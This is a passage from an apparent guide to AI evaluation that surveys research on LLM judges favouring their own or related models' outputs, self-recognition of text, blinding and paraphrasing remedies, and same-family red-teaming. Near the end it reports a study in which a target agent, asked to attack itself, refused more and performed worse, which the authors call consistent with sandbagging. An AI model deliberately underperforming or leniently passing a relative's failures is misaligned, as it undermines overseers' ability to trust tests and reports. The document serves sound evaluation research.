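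The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The winner changed with the order in 55.4% of pairs, and scoring those pairs as 0.5 hides any family preference in them. The lift was 21.1 points among the remaining pairs, but this is not a corrected estimate because it covers only pairs on which judges were consistent. Leaving out the Qwen judge lowered the overall lift to 3.7 points. All four families date from 2024, so newer models may differ.

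### When the verdict concerns safety

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same kind of regression to safety verdicts on newer models. It has 500 prompts about risks to children, such as an adult asking for help to win a child's trust or a lonely teenager becoming dependent on a chatbot. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each scored the replies from 1 (safe) to 5, and the regression counted a score of 1.7 or more as unacceptable.

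The team found some favouritism in a regression on 7,489 individual verdicts, which adjusted for each judge's strictness and each target's failure rate. They saw no strong sign of it when they compared failure rates judge by judge. The regression's same-family coefficient was −0.350, so the odds of an unacceptable verdict were about 30% lower when judge and target came from the same family. If an unrelated judge would fail 30% of a model's replies, a judge from the model's own family would fail about 23%.

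However, this coefficient provides little evidence about leniency toward siblings. The benchmark tested seven models, but the regression's coefficients and number of verdicts indicate that it covered only five: the three judges, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2. The only matches between judge and model were therefore judges grading their own replies. Adding the other two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, with separate terms for "same model" and "same family, different model", would let the regression measure leniency toward siblings.

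Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, do separate the two. They had 12 models from five families answer yes-or-no questions about whether each reply met a particular requirement. Their family measure is a ratio:

family ratio = false-pass rate on relatives' failures ÷ false-pass rate on unrelated models' failures

A ratio of 1 means no family bias. Both rates exclude the judge's own replies. The table gives the ratio for the largest judge in each family on three tests. The first two cover simple instructions such as "use no commas" (IFEval) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench), and a program can check the answers. The third covers medical conversations (HealthBench), where the team had to use the majority verdict of five judges as the reference.

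| Judge | Simple instructions | Programming | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5 | 1.16 | 11.91 | 1.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.10 | 1.62 | 0.89 |

On simple instructions, all 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only three were clearly above 1 after accounting for sampling error. In the medical conversations, the Llama and Claude judges graded models from their own families more harshly than other models.

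GPT-5's ratio of nearly 12 in programming rests on only one pair of models, because gpt-oss-120b was its only relative in the study. GPT-5 was also right in 97% of its programming verdicts, and a judge that makes few errors can have a large ratio even when both rates are small. For example, a judge that passes 0.5% of unrelated models' failures and 6% of a relative's would have a ratio of 12.

The ratio also compares different targets under a single judge, so it has the weakness that Awuni and colleagues identified in pairwise contests, which is that a strong model's mistakes may be subtle enough to fool any judge. This may be why gpt-oss-120b, as judge, had a ratio of 8.95 for GPT-5's failures but only 5.97 for its own. A simple preference for its own family would be unlikely to make it favour another member over itself. When Pombal and colleagues regrouped the programming answers by how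 hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio for its own answers fell from about 20 to between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, and gpt-oss-120b's fell to 1.13 in the hardest. They did this only for judges' own answers, so it is unknown how much of the family ratio would remain after the same regrouping.

The medical scores also show how differences in judges' ability can look like leniency toward family. After adjustment for each judge's average strictness, gpt-oss-120b scored GPT-5 2.0 points below the reference on a 100-point scale, while the ten judges from other families scored it 4.8 points below on average. That gap makes gpt-oss-120b look lenient, but the two Claude judges scored GPT-5 above the reference, by 1.0 and 1.9 points. The low average came mostly from weaker judges that underrated GPT-5, the best model in the study.

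Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, compared story-grading judges trained to have different characters. A judge's character changed its scores for identical stories, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own family. In a crossed regression, the change in scores would show up mainly in α, the judge's general leniency. A developer that gives all its models the same character might therefore get a judge that is lenient toward every model, including its rivals' models.

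### Errors that relatives share

A judge can be too lenient toward models in its own family without preferring them. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* explains that grading an answer amounts to answering the question oneself and checking whether the two answers match. Copies of one model give matching answers more often than different models do, so a judge is more likely to mark a copy's answer as correct, even when the judge and the copy are both wrong.

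Suppose a judge, a target from its own family and a target from another family each answer the same 100 multiple-choice questions with four options, and each gets 80 right. The judge and its relative are both right on 72 questions and give the same wrong answer on another 9. The judge and the unrelated target are both right on 65 and give the same wrong answer on 2. If the judge passes every answer that matches its own, it passes 81 of its relative's answers, including 9 of the 20 wrong ones, and 67 of the unrelated target's, including 2 of the 20 wrong ones. If a judge from the other family behaves the same way, a crossed design will show a same-family bonus of 14 points, although neither judge considered who wrote the answers.

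Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of this kind of similarity, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. A simple count of matching answers won't do, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. CAPA measures how much they agree beyond what their accuracy would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

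Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. For each question, the calculation multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. Expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their mistakes were unrelated. With accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ and *k* options per question, it is

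*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) ÷ (*k* − 1)

The first part is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both happen to pick the same wrong option.

In the example, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 65.3%. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The judge agreed with the unrelated target on 67%, for a CAPA of about 0.05, and with its relative on 81%, for a CAPA of about 0.45.

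Judges in the experiments tended to favour models whose errors resembled their own, according to the technology site The Decoder. Goel and colleagues found this even after accounting for the models' accuracy, and also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. A strong judge from another company may therefore share more of a strong target's blind spots than you would expect from two companies' models. CAPA needs questions with fixed options, so it can't directly measure whether two models overlook the same danger in a long conversation.

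Pombal and colleagues found signs that judges from different families share blind spots. They looked at requirements that every model in the study had failed to meet, so the correct verdict was always "not met". If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, their verdicts on these items would agree no more than chance predicts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the largest judges from the five families scored 0.15 in programming and 0.31 on simple instructions, though the second figure comes from only 60 items. The judges wrongly passed some of the same failures. A crossed design can't detect these shared errors, which also weaken panels of judges, as the title of Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests.

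*Same-family LLM judge bias is real* (Kantamneni, 2026) describes a review system in which four copies of Claude Opus act as chief architect, product head, attacker and researcher. A proposal goes ahead only if none of them rejects it. The roles may direct attention to different problems, but all four reviewers have the same weights, so if Claude Opus tends to miss a particular flaw, they may all miss it.

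Li and colleagues measured preference leakage, a judge's bias toward models trained on its own output. This bias can hide family bias in the crossed design. If family B in the example at the start of this section had trained on judge A's writing, judge A might also give family B a 4-point bonus, raising its pass rate for B from 80% to 84%. The interaction would then shrink from 8 points to 4, even though judge A had become more biased.

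To find out how much of a same-family term comes from shared errors, the tester can have each judge do the target's task before grading. The tester then adds a term to the regression that equals 1 when the judge made the same mistake as the target and 0 otherwise. If γ falls to about zero, shared mistakes are the likely explanation. If γ stays the same, the tester should look for a preference for familiar text or for signs that judges recognise their relatives. Pombal and colleagues found some evidence of recognition when judges graded their own work. In programming, the bias ratio for the nine open-weight judges was 1.88 on answers they identified as their own and 0.72 on their own answers that they failed to identify.

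### Effects on rankings and safety verdicts

A family bias can change a ranking when it is larger than the gap between two models, and many published gaps are small. The average lift of 6.7 points in *Who Judges Matters* is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public chatbot ranking. AlpacaEval uses a different kind of score, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

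Awuni and colleagues also found that when one judge on a panel shared a family with a contestant, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel, which had one judge from each family. Family preference probably accounts for only part of this difference, because removing one judge from the balanced panel also changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes, and many verdicts depended on the order of the answers.

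A judge's bias is less likely to change a ranking when the gaps between models are wide. In the medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of 4.6 points, but it led the next model by 8.2 points in the reference scores, so it would have come first anyway. Nine of the other ten gaps between neighbours were 3.3 points or less, so a 4.6-point bias could have reordered models lower down. In *CAREBench*, GPT-5.4 failed 58.0% of prompts and Claude Opus 4.6 failed 7.0%, far too wide a gap for the measured bias to close. As a judge, Claude Opus 4.6 had 70% of the weight in the final score, but it remained one of the safer models when Krishna-Kumar and colleagues took it off the panel. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2 all failed between 31.9% and 33.6% of prompts, and a biased judge working alone could easily have changed their order.

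A safety verdict usually depends on a fixed limit. Suppose a company will release a model only if a judge fails no more than 5% of its replies. With a bias of the size found in *CAREBench*, a model with a failure rate of 5% to 7% under an unrelated judge would pass under its own. A model with a rate of 20% would drop to about 15% and still be rejected. The bias therefore matters most for models close to the limit, and a company that keeps adjusting its model until it passes will often end up with one of these.

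When the aim is to find breaches, the number of breaches a judge misses matters more than the family ratio. Suppose the library's chatbot breaks its rule in 40 of 200 conversations. An unrelated judge that misses 5% of the breaches reports 38. A related judge with a family ratio of 1.37, GPT-5's figure for medical conversations, misses about 7% and reports 37. A related judge with a ratio of 12 misses 60% and reports 16.

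## Hiding who wrote the answer

Suppose the library finds that its judge passes more breaches by the judge's own model than by another model. The simplest remedy is blinding, which means removing the labels or stylistic signs that show who wrote a reply. Removing the name helps only if the judge was reacting to the name. If the judge can recognise its own writing without a name, the tester has to disguise the writing too. And if the judge simply favours the kind of answer it tends to write, disguise may not be enough. How well blinding works therefore depends largely on whether models can recognise their own text.

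### Can models recognise their own text?

The claim that models can recognise their own writing, and that this biases their grading, comes mainly from *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, which also contained summaries by people. They then showed each model its own summary of an article beside one from another source and asked which was better or, in a separate test, which it had written. They asked every question twice, with the order of the summaries swapped, and averaged the model's confidence.

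GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The other two models did less well, and Llama 2 could reliably distinguish its own summaries only from those written by people. All three models tended to prefer their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was written by a person.

To test whether recognizing their own writing makes models prefer it, the team trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 of the articles to pick out their own summaries, then tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries also increased. Across all the trained and untrained versions, the relationship between accuracy and preference was roughly linear. The pattern held even when the training and test articles came from different collections.

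The team checked whether the training had simply made the summaries better, which would have justified more votes, but judges slightly preferred the summaries from before training. The team also trained versions on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length of two summaries or counting their vowels, and their results fell along the same line.

This correlation doesn't establish the cause, because a single habit could produce both scores. Suppose a model answers both questions by picking whichever summary it rates higher. If it rates its own higher in 70 of 100 pairs, it will score 70% on both recognition and preference without recognising anything. Training a model to pick its own summary for one question may also lead it to do so for another question with the same two options. Panickssery and colleagues wrote that proving the cause would require tools for tracing causes inside a model,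 which did not yet exist. They also had no independent measure of which summary was better, and the GPT models' apparent bias disappeared when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments with their own baseline.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about whether models can recognize their own writing. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words. Every model then read the texts one at a time and said whether it had written them. Only a tenth were its own, so a model that always said no would have been right 90% of the time. The models' average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. When they had to choose the author from a list of all ten, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, no better than guessing. On the long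 texts, 97.7% of their choices were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts.

The models' written reasoning suggests that some of these failures had little to do with the text. In one case, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" because it was uncertain and claiming authorship seemed unwise. In another, it ruled out GPT-5 as the author on the grounds that GPT-5 had not been released yet. A model that answers like this might still grade its own writing differently from other text.

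### How the question changes the answer

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models and found that how well they recognized their own writing depended heavily on the form of the question. Models did better when they compared two texts than when they judged one alone. Accuracy also depended on the kind of text, and on whether it appeared in the user's message or as the model's own earlier reply. Panickssery and colleagues' 73.5% for GPT-4 came from pairs, while the failures in *Know Thyself?* came from single texts, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to. When Panickssery and colleagues tested single summaries, recognition dropped for all three models, and GPT-4 denied writing almost all of them, including its own.

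St. Amand and colleagues found strong signs that models tend to claim whichever text looks better. Models were nearly always right when the other text came from a much weaker model, and did worse than chance when it came from a much stronger one. In pairs, how often a model claimed its own text closely tracked how often it preferred that text. The team also estimated how accurate each model would be against an opponent with an equal public ability rating. In pairs, the estimate was above 50% for 21 of the 23 model set-ups, and clearly above it for 17. Many models therefore seem to have some ability to recognise their own text beyond judging its quality, though it is often modest.

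A model may also contain information about authorship that its answers do not reflect. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed three small models one text at a time and asked who had written it. Average accuracy was between 39% and 49%. The team then worked out who had written each text from the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, and edited the activations so that the model gave the matching answer. Accuracy rose to between 66% and 88%. However, the team's method identified the author, so the result shows only that a model's activations differ between its own text and other text, not that the model uses this difference when grading.

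*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that models react to their own text even when nobody asks about authorship. It measured entropy, which is low when a model is confident about the next token and high when it spreads its predictions over many possibilities. Five models read answers to the same 20 prompts, and each had its lowest entropy on the answers it had written. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. It was also absent in the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which lacks the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

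When asked, the assistant version could often say whether someone else had written the opening of its reply. But its answers did not depend on the internal surprise signal that partly drives the entropy effect. A model therefore seems to use different mechanisms to react to its own text and to report on it, so it could fail the questions in *Know Thyself?* and still be a biased judge. However, G. and Lindsey did not test grading.

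The role a model is told to play can also affect whether it recognises its own writing. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama 3.1 70B write one-sentence news summaries as 22 different characters. In its ordinary role as an assistant, the model gave a probability of 0.89 that it had written the librarian's summaries and only 0.05 that it had written the pirate's, although it had written both. A judge told to act as a strict examiner may therefore recognise different text as its own than a judge without that instruction, so a tester should measure recognition under the instructions used in the real test.

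St. Amand and colleagues came closest to testing whether recognition causes preference, by training models to claim another model's text as their own. After they trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B to claim text by Qwen 3.0 30B, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher on average. Qwen, trained to claim text by a larger GPT-OSS model, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. Recognition can apparently cause preference, even for text the judge did not write, but the evidence is limited. The training had the largest effect when it most resembled the judging task, so some of the effect may be a learned habit of picking a certain style. Llama 3.1 8B, which the team trained only on its own text, mostly ranked that text lower afterwards.

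### Familiarity as a rival explanation

A judge might favour its own answers without recognising them, because it prefers text that it finds easy to predict. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Perplexity is lower for familiar text, and it is usually low for text the model wrote itself.

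The team used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They first measured bias as the difference between two rates of agreement with people. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time, a bias of 52 percentage points. This probably overstates the favouritism. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, and many of the other 278 may have been close calls.

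To test the effect of familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity. Five of the six judges tended to choose the more familiar, lower-perplexity answer, and four did so more strongly than people. For four of the six, having written one of the answers made little difference when the perplexity gap was the same. These judges seemed to choose their own text because it was familiar. But all six were small, early models, and the team could not calculate perplexity for GPT-4, which had shown the largest bias.

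Later evidence suggests that familiarity is part of the explanation. As the previous section described, Awuni and colleagues found that adjusting for predictability cut the measured family preference by 61%. The remaining preference was still statistically significant. However, they calculated predictability from only the first 400 characters of each answer, so a fuller measure might have explained more of it.

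Chae and colleagues argue against familiarity as the explanation for self-preference. In their story-ingredient test, a simple program could identify which model had made a set of choices 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance, yet judges did not favour their own choices on average. But this is a weak test of the perplexity explanation, because the ready-made sentences a model chose were not necessarily easier for it to predict word by word.

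Familiarity also can't fully explain how a model recognizes its own writing. In G.'s experiments, famous passages such as lines from Shakespeare were very easy for Llama to predict, but it hardly ever identified them as its own writing.

For a tester, the two explanations differ mainly in what they imply about related models. A judge that recognises only its own text might grade a sibling fairly. But if the judge favours familiar text, it will tend to favour siblings too, and perhaps any model trained on its family's writing, even when the names are hidden.

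### Removing the names

Labels can bias a judge even when it has no other sign of who wrote something. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues showed judges the same story selections labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model". Half the labels were false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, while the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own, GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's, and six judges did both.

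The team then had one model rewrite a set of research proposals in a uniform style and repeated the test on them. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1. Panickssery and colleagues had seen a similar effect in 2024 on one of their two news collections, where swapping the labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The swap made no clear difference on the other collection.

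The effect of a label can also vary between documents. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Claude scored a text about chess 0.77 higher when the label named a rival. For one judge, Sol, 57% of the measured label bias persisted across documents, but for another, Sonnet, only 19% did. A label test on one or two documents may therefore be misleading. The section on audits describes a label test that Anthropic has run.

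Removing labels takes almost no effort, so a tester should do it anyway. Doing it thoroughly means also removing file names, sign-offs, and any sentence in which a model names itself or its maker.

But removing names may leave most of the bias in place, as *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found with medical answers. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question from best (1) to worst (8), without seeing who had written them. The study's main measure is a difference between ranks:

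Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is 2. A strong model does not get a high bias score just for writing good answers, because every judge ranks the same answers.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. This slightly overstates how far a judge moved its own answer, because each place it gained also pushed the other seven down by an average of a seventh of a place. If all the judges did this equally, each moved its own answer up by about 1.07 places.

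The researchers then repeated the rankings for 200 of the questions with every author's name showing.

| Judge | Bias with names hidden (places) | Bias with names shown (places) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.98 | 2.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.26 | 2.17 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
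| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Average | 1.24 | 1.15 |

On average, the bias was slightly larger when the names were hidden, by 0.09 places (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.15).

This does not necessarily contradict the experiments by Chae and colleagues. They labeled the work as the judge's own, whereas the medical study gave a model's name, which a judge may not connect with itself. Their story selections also had no writing style, so the label was the only obvious clue. The medical answers were in each model's own style, and judges may already have been reacting to that.

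Answer Rank Bias does not show why a judge ranks its own answer higher. For example, a judge that favors caution may write cautious answers and rank all cautious answers highly, whoever wrote them. The other judges may also be wrong about which answers are best, and the study had no completed review by doctors to check their rankings against.

A bias in ranking may not carry over to a test with a fixed pass mark. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. So in a pass-or-fail test, Terra might fail more of its own answers than an outside judge would.

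### Changing the wording

If a judge responds to writing style, the tester can change the style. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried this with five models that answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their answers. They looked at pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. Judges were more likely to choose their own wrong answer when they identified it as theirs in a separate test (correlation 0.63).

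An outside model then replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms. This made judges less likely to recognise their own answers and less likely to choose them when they were wrong. The swap could have worked by making the explanation worse, so Mahbub and Feng also showed the altered answers to judges that had written neither answer in the pair. These judges' verdicts changed much less. In a separate check of 500 examples, people rated the original and altered versions as equal in quality.

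In the next experiment, each judge paraphrased the competing answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Recognition and the preference for wrong answers both increased, whereas the bias should have shrunk again if style were its only cause. Mahbub and Feng argue that, with no difference in style left, judges chose the answer they agreed with. The paraphrase may also have weakened the competitor's argument, which would have had the same effect.

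To test whether a judge's own style or its original belief influenced it more, the researchers paired the competitor's correct choice with an explanation written by the judge, and the judge's wrong choice with an explanation written by the competitor. The three stronger models became more likely to pick the correct choice, so their own style of explanation could outweigh their original belief. The two weaker models became less likely to pick it.

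Some of the bias that the synonyms seemed to reduce may not have been favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues applied their baseline to three of the five judges. Two of them, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, were harsher on their own wrong answers than on other models'. The third, Llama 4 Scout, chose its own wrong answer with a probability of 35.3%, but only 6.5 points of that depended on the answer being its own. A tester who tries rewording should therefore make the same change to another model's bad answers. If the judge catches more of those too, the rewording has done something other than hide the author.

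Rewording an answer cannot correct a blind spot that the grader shares with the model it grades, and it can remove evidence the grader needs. A paraphrase that changes "it's on the shelf" to "it should be available" may make a clear breach of the library's rule look borderline. In a safety test, a paraphrase might soften a threat or drop the one detail that made instructions dangerous. Someone has to compare a sample of the paraphrases with the originals, and the paraphrasing model should not come from the family under test.

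### Changing the judge's activations

A tester with access to the judge's weights can change how the judge processes the answers instead of changing the answers themselves. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Breaking the Mirror* with steering vectors, lists of numbers that they added to a model's activations while it was judging. They used two methods to make the vectors. The first subtracts the average activations for biased verdicts from the average for unbiased ones, so adding the result should push the judge towards unbiased verdicts. The second adjusts the vector step by step until the judge gives the desired verdicts.

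Llama 3.1 8B judged pairs of news summaries, one its own and the other by GPT-3.5. Three outside models decided which summary was better. Steering reversed up to 97% of the judge's biased votes for itself, but it also reversed many correct votes. The last column of the table applies these results to a hypothetical judge that votes on 100 pairs and starts with 30 biased votes for itself, 35 correct votes for itself and 35 correct votes for the other model.

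| Method | Biased votes reversed | Correct votes for itself reversed | Correct votes for the other model reversed | Mistakes in the example (30 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% | 96 |
| Further training | 49% | 11% | 8% | 22 |
| Averaged vector, authors labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% | 40 |
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% | 39 |
| Adjusted vector, authors labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% | 79 |
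| Adjusted vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% | 35 |

The averaged vectors mostly made the judge choose the other summary, whether or not its own was better. Further training corrected just half of the biased votes, but it was the only method that would reduce total mistakes in this example. These results come from one small model and one kind of task. For now, steering is more useful for studying bias than for correcting a real test, and anyone who tries it should count how many correct verdicts it makes wrong.

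### Running a blinding test

A blinding test shows the judge the same replies under different labels and in different words. The library could run one as follows:

1. Collect breaches by the judge's own model and by an unrelated model, and match them in pairs, as when measuring self-preference. Add some replies that follow the rule, to check that the judge does not fail everything.
2. Remove names and other direct clues, then have the judge grade each reply without a label.
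3. Have it grade each reply again in a new conversation with the label "your own reply", and in another with "a reply by another model". Each reply then gets one true label and one false one.
4. Have an outside model paraphrase all the replies, from both sources. Check that every breach is still a breach, and have the judge grade these versions without labels.
5. In separate conversations, show the judge pairs of replies of similar quality and ask which one it wrote, before and after paraphrasing.

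Suppose there are 100 breaches from each source, and the judge wrongly passes these numbers:

| Condition | Passes its own model's breaches | Passes the other model's breaches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Labelled as its own | 38 | 28 | 10 |
| Labelled as another model's | 24 | 14 | 10 |
| Paraphrased, no label | 23 | 19 | 4 |

The label changes the verdict on 14 breaches from each source, so the library should remove labels. But the difference of 10 between the two sources is the same whatever the label, so something in the replies must be causing it. Paraphrasing the replies reduces the difference to 4, which suggests that style accounts for much of it. The judge also passes 20 of the other model's unlabelled breaches, so the library needs a better judge or a clearer rubric too.

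With only 100 pairs, even the difference of 10 could be due to chance. The library would need several hundred pairs to tell whether paraphrasing had reduced the difference.

Other patterns point to other causes:

| Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The difference appears only when labels are true | The judge is reacting to the label | Remove labels and other direct clues |
| The difference shrinks after paraphrasing, and so does recognition | The judge is reacting to its own style | Paraphrase the replies, or use a judge from another family |
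| The difference shrinks, but the judge could not recognise its replies even before paraphrasing | Familiar wording, or recognition that the question failed to detect | Compare replies that the judge finds equally predictable |
| The difference remains after paraphrasing | Shared beliefs, or clues that survived | Check the facts independently, or use a judge with different weaknesses |
| Paraphrasing changes verdicts on both sources equally | The rewriting changed the content or quality | Discard those paraphrases and try a lighter edit |

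## Having a model attack its own family

Blinding can make a judge fairer, but it doesn't help if the attacker probes too gently. So a tester who uses an attacker from the same family as the target needs to know whether it is worse at searching for faults than an outside attacker would be.

### Three causes of weak probing

An attacker may refuse the job, because developers train most chatbots to turn down harmful requests and a request to write an attack often looks like one. It may also accept the job but write messages that rarely work. Even a skilled attacker may never think of the situation in which a fault appears. For example, an attacker that confuses audiobooks with printed copies has no reason to ask the library's chatbot about a title that exists only as an audiobook.

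A model that attacks poorly because it refuses or lacks skill may do just as badly against a model from another family. Failing to think of attacks that would work is more likely when the target is from the attacker's own family, because models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. To tell these causes apart, a tester can have attackers from two families each attack targets from both, and record refusals, successes and the faults that each attacker exposes.

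| Cause | What the tester would see | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Many requests produce no attack, or only a token one | A version of the attacker without safeguards |
| Lack of skill | The attacker writes attacks, but few succeed against any target | Training, more attempts, or practice on the target |
| Shared gap in imagination | Attacks succeed, but outsiders keep finding faults that the relative missed | Attackers from other families, and people |

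### Asking a target to attack itself

*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, helps to attack itself. The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1. A program checked whether each attack had achieved its goal, so bias in grading could not affect the results.

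After each failed attack, a model had to explain the failure and then write a better attack. The team gave each job either to the target, in the conversation where it had just resisted the attack, or to a separate session of the same model.

| Who explained the failure | Who wrote the next attack | Tasks on which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% |
| Target | Separate session | 63.2% |
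| Target | Target | 46.2% |

The target's explanations were more useful than those from a separate session, apparently because the target still had access to everything that had happened, including its own reasoning. When the team removed that reasoning, the success rate fell by 6 to 17 percentage points. The rate also dropped sharply when the target had to write the next attack in addition to giving explanations.

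Refusals explain part of the drop. They rose from 13.9% of tasks to 47.8% when the target wrote the attacks, and the increase depended heavily on the software around the model. In one framework, GPT-5.1's refusal rate rose from about zero to 84%, but it still succeeded on more than 40% of tasks, so a refusal evidently did not always end the search. In another, it refused only 3.6% of tasks, yet its success with direct attacks fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues consider this consistent with sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but they don't claim to know the motive. A model may also write worse attacks because its conversation is already full of another task.

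The separate attacker was the same model as the target and still attacked well, so these results don't show that models go easy on relatives. The weakness came from attacking within the target's own conversation.

The weakness was also smaller in a newer model. With GPT-5.5, giving both jobs to the target worked slightly better than giving both to separate sessions in three of four tests, by 0.7 to 4.9 points. But the team ran these tests on a selected subset of tasks, and the paper gives no margins of error.

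An easy remedy is for the tester to ask the target why an attack failed, then start a fresh conversation to write the next one. The tester could also give the explanation to an attacker from another family, though Kang and colleagues did not try this. If the attacker still refuses, a developer can use a version without safeguards, as Anthropic did when it tested Claude Opus 4.8. Some models have also declined to act as auditors, as discussed in the section on checking the grader against known flaws.

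### Does a model know its own weak points?

One argument for using a relative is that it may have information about the target that an outsider lacks, which researchers call privileged access. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training Llama 3.1 70B to predict simple features of its own answers, such as the second character or whether a number would be even, and then training GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new kinds of question, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o, the stronger model. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More examples did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

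The advantage disappeared on behaviour that a safety tester would care about more. When asked to predict whether a user's hint or challenge would sway Llama's answer, GPT-4o was correct 76.5% of the time and Llama itself 74.5%. Models also predicted features of their own longer replies, such as the name of a story's main character, no better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. Without special training, they did little better than that even on the simple questions.

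Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found a larger advantage on a different task. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict how Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint. After training, Qwen3-8B's predictions were fully correct 83.4% of the time, up from 8.9% before training and compared with 58.1% for a Llama model trained the same way.

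In another experiment, the team trained several models to describe what particular patterns in Llama 3.1 8B's activations responded to. Some of the models were close relatives, which makes this experiment more informative about families. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own patterns, while its predecessor Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 and a version with extra training as an assistant scored 77.1. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B reached 74.1 at best, and Qwen3-8B 70.3. A close relative may therefore share most of whatever advantage a model has in explaining itself, but a bigger model from the same family may not.

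Other researchers doubt that models introspect at all. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that differences in training between two models may make one better at predicting itself, without any introspection. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites an experiment in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature than that of other models. This setting controls how varied a model's output is.

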